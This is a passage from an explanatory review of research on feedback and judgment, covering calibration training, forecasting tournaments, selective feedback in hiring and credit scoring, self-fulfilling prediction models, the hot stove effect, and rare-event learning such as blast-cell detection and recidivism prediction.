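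The two skills are less clearly separate than the table suggests. On the easy slides, neither the fall in overconfidence after performance feedback nor the gain in discrimination after the lecture was reliably larger than the control group's. The students who received performance feedback had also been told to avoid extreme answers, and they took the second test directly afterwards with their graphs and notes still available, so they may simply have followed the advice. *Developing expert political judgment*, a study of forecasting tournaments, criticises earlier training research on similar grounds, including its reliance on students and on training sessions as short as 10 to 15 minutes. It cites both Stone and Opel and Benson and Önkal as examples of brief training.

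### Making people work with the feedback

Performance feedback does not always lower confidence. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, needed three experiments to find a form that did. Participants played a lawyer predicting whether prospective jurors would allow a terminally ill patient to end their own life. The jurors were randomly chosen respondents to an American survey, so trick questions can't explain the results. Participants saw five facts about each juror, such as age and religious attendance. Many could also click to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right for 74 per cent of new cases.

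In the first experiment, students judged 120 jurors, with or without outcome feedback, and then 60 more without it. Among students who had no equation, those given feedback ended up 75 per cent confident and 62 per cent right, while those given none ended up 76 per cent confident and 61 per cent right. Seeing 120 outcomes on closely related questions had made no real difference to their confidence or accuracy.

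Feedback did lower the students' opinion of their own record, but they didn't take this into account when they judged the next juror. Sieck and Arkes later asked the students who had the equation how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Those who had received feedback guessed 49 per cent and the others guessed 61 per cent. The true figure was about 25 per cent.

In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes gave outcome feedback to all 148 paid participants. Some also saw bar charts comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, and had to say whether they were overconfident. This did not reduce overconfidence either. Sieck and Arkes suspect that people either ignored the charts or decided that the first set of jurors had been unusually tricky. There was also less to correct, because overconfidence was only 7 or 8 points without the charts.

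In the third experiment, 75 students judged a first set of jurors without seeing any outcomes. Half of them then saw a chart and had to enter from memory their average confidence, their accuracy, and which way and how far they should adjust their confidence. They could not go on until the entries were correct. On the next set of jurors, these students were overconfident by 6 points and the others by 10.

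Both groups were 74 per cent confident, but the students who had done the exercise were right 68 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the others, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was smaller. They had consulted the equation for 68 per cent of the jurors, compared with 48 per cent in the other group. Sieck and Arkes think the exercise did lower the students' confidence, but that seeing the equation's confidence, which averaged about 75 per cent, then raised it again.

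A separate check without the equation gives this some support. In that check, the exercise left accuracy about the same and lowered confidence from 75 to 71 per cent, although the difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test. The students were still 13 points overconfident afterwards. The larger benefit of learning that they were overconfident was that they looked for help.

### Weather forecasters and forecasting tournaments

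Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated professionals. Stone and Opel attribute this partly to training, because meteorology students learn to turn what they know into probabilities, while most medical and clinical psychology courses teach the signs of illness and leave students to work out the probabilities themselves. Onkal and Muradoglu cite field studies from 1984 and 1985 in which calibration feedback worked for forecasters. The job also helps because forecasters answer the same kind of question every day, state a number and learn the result soon afterwards. Comparing them with doctors therefore cannot show how much of their calibration comes from feedback.

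Keren found in 1987 that expert bridge players judged their chances of making a contract extremely well, while less experienced players were overconfident. He attributed the experts' accuracy to practice in which they regularly saw how their contracts turned out. It may also be that players who misjudge their chances seldom become experts.

Feedback comes much more slowly in political forecasting, and the experts in Tetlock's earlier study were persistently overconfident. Forecasters in a later tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, were much less so. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. Forecasters were overconfident by 3 per cent on average, and by 1 per cent if they had received training and worked in teams.

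The researchers varied training and teamwork experimentally, so they can attribute effects to them. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. It taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where possible. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution. Teams, which worked together only online, made more accurate forecasts than individuals and were slightly better calibrated.

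The researchers did not vary feedback. Tetlock's earlier experts had lacked training, practice, timely feedback and incentives for accuracy, and the researchers designed the tournament to improve all of these together. The rise in accuracy over time also doesn't show that people were learning from outcomes. As news arrived about a question, accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate, which would happen even if nobody had learned anything from earlier questions.

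Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice also tested training in a smaller tournament, reported in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, in which 153 business students made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence. The analysis compared students matched on other characteristics, which is weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

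To isolate the effect of outcome feedback, tournament organizers would have to keep some forecasters from learning what happened, which is hardly possible when the answers are in the news. They could more easily test the effect of performance feedback by showing a random half of the forecasters their Brier scores and calibration graphs and leaving the others to track their own accuracy.

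## Seeing outcomes only for the cases one accepts

Feedback is selective when people learn the outcomes of only some cases, usually the ones they accepted. A recruiter sees sales figures only for the people she hires, a lender sees repayments only from the borrowers it approves, and a doctor sees results only for the patients she sends for a test. A reviewer who rejects a piece of AI-written work may never learn that it was sound. Forecasters in a tournament, by contrast, eventually learn the answer to every question, whatever they predicted.

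In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise their 1978 model of how people who see outcomes only for the cases they accept become confident in judgments with little or no validity. In the model, the success rate a judge sees depends on her skill, the base rate, the selection ratio (the share of cases she accepts), and how being accepted affects people.

### Success without skill

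Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants would do well in a job, and the recruiter hires 20 of them with no more skill than if she had drawn names from a hat. On average, 16 of her 20 hires will succeed. If the firm also gives new staff training that rescues half of those who would otherwise fail, 18 will succeed. In general, for a judge with no skill,

success rate among hires = *b* + *t* × (1 − *b*)

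where *b* is the base rate and *t* is the share of would-be failures that the training turns into successes. Here that is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The table shows how all 100 applicants would have done without the training.

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 16 | 4 |
| Rejected | 64 | 16 |

The recruiter sees only the top row. She may take 16 successes out of 20 as proof of good judgment, but 64 of the 80 people she turned away would also have succeeded. That is the same 80 per cent, so the people she hired were no more likely to succeed than the people she rejected. Rejecting many good applicants was unavoidable, since even a perfect judge with only 20 jobs to fill would have had to turn away 60 of them.

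A perfect judge would have had 20 successes, so at this base rate skill could add only four to what picking at random would produce, or two once the firm provides training. Luck can easily produce a difference of that size. Even without training, a recruiter who picks at random will see 18 or more successes in 20 about one time in five.

Accepting a smaller share of cases also makes a weak judge look better. Suppose that half of all applicants would succeed and that a recruiter's ratings correlate with later performance at only 0.3. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, hiring the better-rated half gives a success rate of 60 per cent, and hiring only the top tenth gives 71 per cent. So a recruiter at a popular firm with ten applicants for each job will have a better record than an equally able one with two.

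A recruiter may also overrate her judgment because of how she remembers outcomes. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which the psychologist W. K. Estes found that people remembered outcomes as counts rather than proportions. A recruiter who counts her successes will have more of them every year, however she chooses candidates. To work out her success rate, she would have to remember her failures too. To judge her skill, she would also need the success rate among the people she rejected, which she never saw.

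The model produced overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions, and an experiment with professionals gives it some support. Waller and colleagues asked auditors to judge internal controls, the checks that firms use to prevent errors and fraud. They expected that when outcome feedback was incomplete, factors unrelated to ability would influence the auditors' opinions of their own judgment, and the results mostly supported this. Those opinions may affect how well auditors learn from experience and how much they rely on decision aids.

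### Actions that make predictions come true

The training in the recruiter's firm helped everyone she hired, but learning is even harder when people treat cases differently depending on what they predict. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. If good service brings bigger tips, his tips will confirm his belief every evening, even if he can't tell which customers are generous.

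A waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well could test his predictions by giving some of those customers poor service and giving good service to some he expects to tip badly. Suppose the tables he favours usually leave £6 and the others £3. If the tables he normally neglects also leave £6 when he serves them well, his predictions were worthless and he has been losing £3 at each of those tables. If they still leave £3, he was right about them, but the experiment may have cost him money, because generous customers who got poor service may have left less than usual.

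The waiter could avoid most of this cost by running only half of the experiment, serving everyone well for a few evenings. Any remaining difference in tips would then reflect the customers rather than the service. Even this has a drawback in a busy restaurant, because time spent on one table is taken from another.

Einhorn called tasks like this "outcome-irrelevant learning structures". When people misunderstand how a task produces its outcomes, good outcomes don't correct poor judgment and may even reinforce it.

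A statistical model can have the same problem, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts from the growth rate of a patient's tumour whether the patient will live another six months. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

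Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Under the new policy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20 per cent. The model predicted that these patients would do worse than the others, and its discrimination has improved because more of them now die within six months, which doubles the difference in survival between the groups.

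Conversely, if doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the model's discrimination will fall because the treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or nobody. They also show that a model is useless for choosing treatments if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, because its forecasts can stay right for each group only if the new policy has not changed any group's outcomes.

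A recruiter who gives her favourites the best sales territories can't reliably test her judgment by writing down forecasts and checking them a year later, because the territories help her favourites succeed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem together with the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants. In one of its examples, a model accepts only one type of applicant and all of them succeed, so its data provide no reason to try anyone else.

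### Filling in the missing outcomes

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people who had learned a simple decision task from selective feedback performed no worse for it. They had partly reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task. If people stored only the outcomes they saw, selective feedback should badly harm their judgment. A recruiter, for example, would remember mostly successes and have few failures to compare them with.

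Elwin and colleagues' explanation is that people who don't learn a case's outcome fill in the one they think most likely. A recruiter who turns down a weak applicant, for example, would remember him as a failure. In three later experiments, the researchers tested different assumptions about what people remember when they get no feedback, using a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to the cases they remember. The results favoured the assumption that people store the outcome they expected.

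In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) found that, after 300 practice cases, people who had seen the outcome of every case performed slightly better than people who had seen outcomes only for the cases they accepted. The base rate of good cases was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. People with selective feedback generally accepted fewer cases, except when the base rate was 20 per cent. This pattern would be expected if people assume that the cases they rejected would have turned out badly, which is reasonable when good cases are rare but too pessimistic when they are common. Their simulations suggest that overconfidence in the absence of feedback may also have contributed.

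Filling in the outcomes of rejected cases with what one expected helps only if those expectations are right, and otherwise misleads. For example, two recruiters might each hire 20 of 100 applicants, see 16 of them succeed, and assume that the other 80 would all have failed, when only one of them is right about those 80.

| | Skilled recruiter | Recruiter with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hires who succeed | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
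| Rejected applicants who would have succeeded | 14 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| True base rate | 30% | 80% |
| Her estimate from hires alone | 80% | 80% |
| Her estimate after filling in failures | 16% | 16% |
| Filled-in failures that are correct | 66 of 80 | 16 of 80 |

The skilled recruiter benefits from assuming that the applicants she rejects would have failed. Her estimate of the base rate is now 14 points too low instead of 50 points too high, and most of the failures she assumes are real, so she has a useful set of bad applicants to compare with the good ones. The recruiter with no skill comes to believe that 16 per cent of applicants are suitable when 80 per cent are. She also believes that most of the people she picks succeed and that nobody she rejects would have, which looks like evidence of superb judgment. Both recruiters have seen the same outcomes, so neither can tell from her own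 record whether she is skilled.

*Living and Learning* (Elwin, 2012) reports two experiments that used a recruitment task to test how incorrect beliefs survive. When people were trying to perform well, they hired relatively few applicants, and the results seemed to confirm the beliefs they had started with. For example, a recruiter who wrongly thinks that only graduates can sell will hire graduates, and if most applicants would succeed, most of her hires will too. When people were trying to learn, they hired more applicants, saw a more representative set of outcomes and revised their beliefs. People who hired fewer applicants also came to think that fewer were suitable, as they would if they assumed that the applicants they rejected would have failed. False impressions can also last because people avoid an option after bad experiences with it, as Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues discuss in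 *The road not taken* (2026).

Some people do correct for selection. In three more recent experiments, many participants seemed to judge new cases by comparing them with remembered ones, and most of them filled in the missing outcomes as failures. But almost as many seemed to use a model of the task that accounted for how their own choices had determined which outcomes they saw. People tended to use the same approach across tasks, although they relied more on remembered cases when they were less certain how a task worked. If that is also true outside the laboratory, a recruiter is most likely to fill in missing outcomes when she is new to a job and has had little chance to test her expectations.

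Lenders building credit-scoring models have to decide how to treat the missing outcomes of applicants they rejected, and some can check whether filling them in works. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from Monedo, a lender that had approved some loans at random. They measured a model's discrimination as the probability that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5. A model trained only on accepted applicants scored 0.798 on the randomly approved loans.

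When the researchers added the rejected applicants to the training data and labelled them all as defaulters, the score fell to 0.668. Monedo had accepted only 20 to 40 per cent of applicants, so it had probably turned away many who would have repaid. A more cautious method filled in outcomes for only some of the rejected applicants and raised the score to 0.817. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in an outcome only where human experts consistently make the same prediction. That would remove many doubtful guesses but preserve any mistake that all the experts share.

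### Overlooking the missing cases

People can fill in a missing outcome only if they notice that it is missing. A recruiter at least reads the applications she rejects, but in many situations people never see the missing cases. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied what people do in that case. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If they guessed "above", the computer showed them all the other numbers above 100, adding lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting.

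A participant might see 130, guess "above", and then see 150, 110 and 110 as well. These four numbers average 125. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, so they are probably around 70, and the best estimate is (500 + 70 + 70) / 6, or about 107. A control group had the same information without having to think about selection, because the computer showed them 70 in place of each hidden low number and 130 in place of each hidden high one.

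People who had to allow for the hidden numbers themselves gave estimates that leaned more towards their first guess than the control group's did. Few of them made a partial correction. Among participants whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87 per cent either allowed fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them and averaged the numbers on the screen.

Many people apparently didn't think of the hidden numbers. A reminder on the screen to consider them cut neglect by about half. In another comparison, Enke replaced the high numbers, which had all been 130, with awkward ones such as 104, 128 and 148. The low numbers were always 70, so anyone who had guessed "above" could work out a hidden number just as easily as before. But neglect increased substantially, even though people spent longer on the problem. They seem to have concentrated on the harder arithmetic instead of asking what was missing.

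Reminding a recruiter of the candidates she rejected may help less if she has made wrong assumptions about how they would have done. She already remembers them and thinks her assumptions are correct.

People can take account of missing cases when they know why the cases are missing. In four experiments reported in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), people drew different conclusions from the same evidence depending on why cases were missing. In *Censor Detection*, people filled in missing data when a sample was sparse or did not have the shape they expected. A recruiter who expects most of her hires to succeed, and finds that most do, has no such reason to suspect that anything is missing.

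Sometimes people hear about the options they turned down only when those options turned out well, or only when they turned out badly. A recruiter, for example, may hear that an applicant she rejected has become a rival's best seller, but never hear about those who failed elsewhere. Plonsky and Teodorescu (2020) ran five experiments on this, reported in *The influence of biased exposure to forgone outcomes*. Some people learned what the other option would have given them only when it was better than what they got, and others only when it was worse. Participants could easily infer the results they did not see, because being told nothing meant that the other option was no better, in the first group, or no worse, in the second.

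Even so, people chose the other option more often after hearing only about its better results than after hearing only about its worse ones. Compared with hearing every result, hearing only the worse ones changed people's choices more than hearing only the better ones. These one-sided reports had very little effect when the task included rare disasters.

### Accepting some cases one would reject

A judge who tests a method only on accepted cases can be badly misled about how well it works. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender that tested its scoring model on previously accepted borrowers would have expected about 1.4 per cent of the loans it approved to go bad. On a representative set of applicants, the figure was about 21 per cent. The test on accepted borrowers included few risky applicants for the model to approve by mistake, because the lender had already rejected most of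 them.

A fairer test would be for the two recruiters with identical records to each hire five people at random from those they would otherwise reject, and treat them like all their other hires. Three or more of the five would succeed about 94 per cent of the time for the recruiter with no skill, but only about 4 per cent of the time for the skilled recruiter.

If the skilled recruiter hires these five people in place of her usual choices, she can expect about three fewer successes, because each has a 17.5 per cent chance of succeeding instead of 80 per cent. The recruiter with no skill can expect no fewer. As with the waiter, the experiment worsens the expected results only for someone whose judgment is good, and neither recruiter knows beforehand whether hers is.

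A recruiter who hires some applicants she would normally reject, to see how they perform, can make fewer bad hires by choosing borderline applicants instead of picking at random. She would learn from their performance whether her standard is too high, but little about the applicants she ranked lowest. She could also favour the applicants she is least certain about.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tried this last approach with data from a Fortune 500 company choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. A conventional algorithm chose the applicants who seemed most likely to receive and accept an offer. An exploring algorithm ranked applicants by the most optimistic plausible estimate of that chance, so if two had the same predicted chance, it chose the one whose prediction was less certain.

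| Who chose the interviewees | Share eventually hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration therefore lowered the hiring rate by 5 percentage points, although both algorithms did much better than the recruiters. Among interviewed applicants, how likely a recruiter was to pick someone had almost no relation to whether the company eventually hired them.

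Li and colleagues had a selective feedback problem of their own, because they knew the outcomes only for people the company had interviewed. They estimated the outcomes of the others from interviewed applicants with similar characteristics. This works if the recruiters relied only on information that the researchers also had, which is plausible here because the recruiters worked from résumés and did not meet the applicants. It would not work for a recruiter who rejects applicants because of her impression on meeting them. The main results also concern who got hired, and Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small subset of hires.

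Firms can get some of this evidence without extra hires if their judges disagree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one judge may accept a case that another would reject. Suppose a firm assigns applicants to recruiters at random. A strict recruiter hires 20 of her 100 applicants, and 16 succeed. A lenient one hires 40 of his 100, and 32 succeed. Both have a success rate of 80%, so her stricter standard gained the firm nothing. Li and colleagues could make a similar comparison because the company they studied assigned applicants to screeners at random. The people selected by strict screeners did no better than those selected by lenient ones. But this method provides no evidence about applicants whom every recruiter would reject.

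Exploration leaves lenders with bad debt. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes a sample of customers to whom the German lender Kreditech had granted loans without scoring them. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it had accepted in the usual way. That figure understates the risk of lending to rejected applicants, because the sample also included people whom Kreditech would have accepted anyway. Kreditech normally accepted about 69 per cent of applicants. If the sample had the same mix, the people it would have rejected defaulted roughly three times as often as its usual customers.

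*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) describes a method that accepts some cases from every group of applicants to see how they turn out, while keeping the share of bad acceptances below a fixed limit. In tests on real data, the method identified more of the good cases in every group, with a small loss in predictive performance.

Even a small immediate loss may put people off, because the benefit comes only later. Einhorn and Hogarth were not sure that people who understood the waiter's dilemma would choose to learn. A recruiter whose bonus depends on this year's hires has good reason not to, even if the firm would gain. In Elwin's experiments, people hired more widely when their task was to learn, so a firm could set aside a few jobs each year for applicants the recruiter would normally reject, and not count those hires toward her bonus.

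## Avoidance after bad outcomes, and events too rare to learn from

A bad outcome may also stop a recruiter from seeing later ones. Suppose she hires a graduate of a university she hasn't tried before, he does badly, and she never hires from there again. If most of its graduates are better than he was, she won't find out. If he had done unusually well, she would have hired more of them, and their results would have corrected her overly high opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

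Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true average is 0. Learners estimate its value by averaging the results they have seen, and try it a second time only if they won the first time.

| First result | Second result | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Not tried | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |

The average estimate is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25, even though the learners all calculate correctly and every four of them see, on average, three wins and three losses between them. The average is negative because those who lose the first time stop, while those who win try again and half of them lose. If everyone tried twice, half of the first-round losers would win the second time, and the average estimate would be 0.

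The bias grows with the stakes. If the option pays +10 or −10, learners' average estimate is −2.5, but after one try they correctly value an option that always pays 0. People who learn this way will therefore seem to dislike risk even if they don't. Denrell and March found that the same process also biases learners against new options.

They also found that slower learning reduces the bias. For example, if learners always tried the option twice, and then a third time unless they had lost both times, their average estimate after three rounds would be −0.08, compared with −0.33 for learners who stop at the first loss. But when an option really is bad, slower learners have to go through a second bad result to confirm the first.

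### Cutting back instead of stopping

A firm with a low opinion of one university may still hire a few of its graduates when it can't fill its places from elsewhere. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that sampling less after bad results, even without stopping, is enough to produce the bias. In one of his examples, learners draw two results from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two is positive, they draw ten more, and if it is negative, they draw only one more. Their final estimates average −0.14, and 59 per cent are below zero.

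The reason is that a bad start counts for more in the final average. If the first two results average +1, they make up 2 of the 12 results, so the learner can expect to end with an estimate of 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, they make up 2 of only 3 results, and the expected estimate is −0.67. In general, if *w* is the share of all results that come from the first round, then

average final estimate = true mean + covariance of the first-round average and *w*

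The later results are right on average, so the remaining error is the first round's error multiplied by its weight, *w*. When people collect more results after a good start, *w* is smaller after good starts than after bad ones. The covariance between *w* and the first round's error is then negative, and people's estimates are too low on average. The bias reverses if people collect more results after a bad start. A manager who looked closely only at new hires who began badly would tend to overrate her staff, because she would never correct her impression of those who began well by luck.

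More sophisticated learners, such as Bayesians, can give less weight to one or two bad results by combining them with what they know about how such options usually turn out. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, but that more than half are still below the average value of such options (58 per cent in a simulation with noisy results). The estimates balance out because most of the low ones are only slightly low, while the high ones are fewer but more extreme. Most recruiters can therefore think poorly of a university without any of them being prejudiced or reasoning badly.

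### The BeanFest experiments

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, studied this kind of learning with a computer game called BeanFest. Players see beans that vary in shape and number of speckles, and decide whether to eat each one. Half the beans add 10 points of energy and half take 10 away, but players find out which only by eating them. In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then sorted them into good and bad. They classified 77 per cent of the bad beans correctly but only 61 per cent of the good ones.

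In a second experiment, with 208 students, Fazio and colleagues told some players what each rejected bean would have done. These players learned good and bad beans equally well, while the rest still learned the bad ones better. The missing outcomes therefore explain the gap better than the possibility that losses hold people's attention.

The gap also narrowed when players had more reason to explore. When good beans added 10 points and bad ones took away only 2, players ate 73 per cent of the beans they came across. When good beans added 2 and bad ones took away 10, players ate 63 per cent, and the gap in what they learned was larger.

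In the last experiment, 75 students read a note, supposedly from an earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes called these beans good and others called them bad, and the advice was false for half of the students. Students who wrongly expected the beans to be good had learned to avoid them by the fourth of the 15 times they came up. Most of those who wrongly expected them to be bad kept avoiding them to the end, and this group did far worse than any other when students had to classify the beans.

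Players tended to classify beans they had never seen as bad, even when these looked equally like known good beans and known bad ones. They did this whether or not they had learned the effects of the beans they rejected, so missing feedback did not cause all of their pessimism. People seem to need less resemblance to call something bad than to call it good, and showing them more outcomes may not change that.

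In a follow-up, Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007), in *Attitude learning through exploration*, tested more general advice with 90 students. Some students read that most beans were good, so they should eat when in doubt, and others that most were bad, so they should not. Students who followed the advice to eat freely learned to recognize good and bad beans about equally well. But they had chosen to follow it, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

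The students' ratings of their own strategy did not reflect how much they were learning. Students who had eaten more bad beans rated their strategy lower, but those who had eaten more good beans did not rate it higher. Among students advised to eat little, those who followed the advice most closely rated their strategy highest, though they had seen little that could prove it wrong.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, describes a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin in which executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. The hot stove effect would produce this pattern, but some executives may instead have learned a sound lesson about debt.

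### Rare events in small samples

When bad results are rare, most people won't have experienced one, so they won't have been put off. Suppose 1 in 100 of a supplier's invoices contains an error and a clerk checks 50 of them. The chance that she finds no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Errors among 50 invoices | Chance | Clerk's estimate of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 0% |
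| One | 30.6% | 2% |
| Two or more | 8.9% | 4% or more |

If many clerks each checked 50 invoices from a supplier with a 1 per cent error rate, their average estimate of that rate would be right. But three in five clerks would think the supplier never makes mistakes, and the rest would estimate at least double the true rate. A clerk who finds no errors in 50 invoices can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 6 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one error, a clerk would have to check about 300 invoices.

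Now suppose that each clerk drops the supplier at the first error. Three in five still reach 50 invoices without finding one and trust the supplier completely. The others stop with estimates ranging from 2 per cent, if the error was on the 50th invoice, to 100 per cent, if it was on the first. The average estimate is about 4 per cent, four times the true rate. Most clerks are too trusting because errors are rare, and the rest are too wary and will stay that way because they have stopped checking.

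*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) examined how people treat rare events they have to discover for themselves. In the study, 100 students in Israel chose between pairs of options. Half read the odds. The other half could click two buttons as often as they liked, seeing a random result from one of the options each time, before making a single choice for real money.

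| Choice | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after clicking |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of winning 32 points, or 3 points for sure | 48% | 20% |
| A 10% chance of losing 32 points, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

Students who clicked were less attracted by a rare prize and less afraid of a rare loss. They typically made only about 15 clicks per pair, or seven per option. In the first choice, 18 of the 25 students who clicked never saw the 32 points. Across all six pairs, 78 per cent of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

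Psychologists say that people "underweight" a rare event when it affects their choices less than its probability warrants. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a dispute about whether this word fits what the students did. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the cause is sampling error, meaning that people may give the right weight to what they have seen but have not seen the event often enough. If so, the clerk has no psychological bias to overcome and just needs to check more invoices.

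*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference in choices between people who read the odds and people who learned about them from experience. But a difference remained even when there was almost no sampling error, so Fox and Hadar were only partly right. Some of the remaining difference may arise because people tend to give a rare event too much weight when they know it only from a description.

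### Looking for something rare

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are seldom there. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare than when they are common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested how feedback contributes to this effect. Observers judged whether white blood cells in pictures were blast cells, which are abnormal and often a sign of leukaemia.

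The analysis covered 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Each person judged 360 cells with feedback after every answer and 360 without, in random order. In both sets, half of the first 120 cells were blast cells, but a fifth of the remaining 240 were. None of the participants knew these proportions beforehand.

Lyu and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of blast cells that a person correctly calls "blast", the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cells that the person wrongly calls "blast", and *z* converts each rate into units of a bell curve. Then

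*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

*d*′ measures discrimination, and the criterion measures bias towards one answer. A criterion of zero means no bias, and a positive value means a bias towards answering "absent".

With feedback, both novices and professionals became more inclined to answer "absent" once blast cells became rare, although the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. Feedback did not improve either group's discrimination (*d*′), which was higher for the professionals throughout.

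The table shows how such a shift affects an observer with a *d*′ of 1 who judges 1,000 cells, of which 200 are blast cells. It compares a criterion of 0 with one of 0.9.

| | Criterion 0 | Criterion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Blast cells missed, out of 200 | 62 | 131 |
| False alarms, out of 800 normal cells | 247 | 65 |
| Correct answers | 69% | 80% |

With a criterion of 0, the observer would learn of about four false alarms for every miss, so saying "blast" less often is a natural response. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep the two kinds of error in balance. In this example, the shift makes the observer more accurate but more than doubles the number of missed blast cells. It prevents 182 false alarms but adds 69 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a sign of leukaemia is probably far worse than that.

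The lean can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Novices who did the set with feedback first had an average criterion of 0.89 on the other set, even though half of the cells were blast cells again. Novices who began without feedback had a criterion of 0.04 on the same kind of cells. The first group had not adjusted by the end of the 120 cells. The observer in the example would get 63 per cent of such cells right with a criterion of 0.9, compared with 69 per cent with a criterion of 0.

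The groups in this experiment were small, and a rate of one in five is not very rare. The ground truth was also imperfect, because it came from three specialists' ratings, and all three agreed on only 547 of the 748 pictures. But the main result fits earlier work on screeners, radiologists and people who match faces or fingerprints.

Withholding feedback also has risks. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked people to say whether dots were blue or purple. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rarer. Lyu and colleagues found no reliable shift of this kind with blood cells, and this effect seems less consistent than the low-prevalence effect.

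### Learning a low base rate

Lin, Jung and colleagues (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020) expected feedback to help because it would teach people how rare an outcome was. In four experiments, 645 people online each read 50 short descriptions of real offenders and estimated the chance that each offender would reoffend. The researchers counted any estimate above 50 per cent as a prediction of reoffending. About half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each prediction whether the offender had reoffended.

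The experiments followed up a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, in which untrained people predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts use. Everyone in that study received feedback, and nearly half of the defendants had been rearrested. Lin and colleagues used the same defendants but also asked some people to predict rearrest for violent crime, which was much less common. The figures for people with feedback come from their last ten predictions.

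| Correct predictions | Any crime (base rate 48%) | Violent crime (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Always predicting no rearrest | 52% | 89% |

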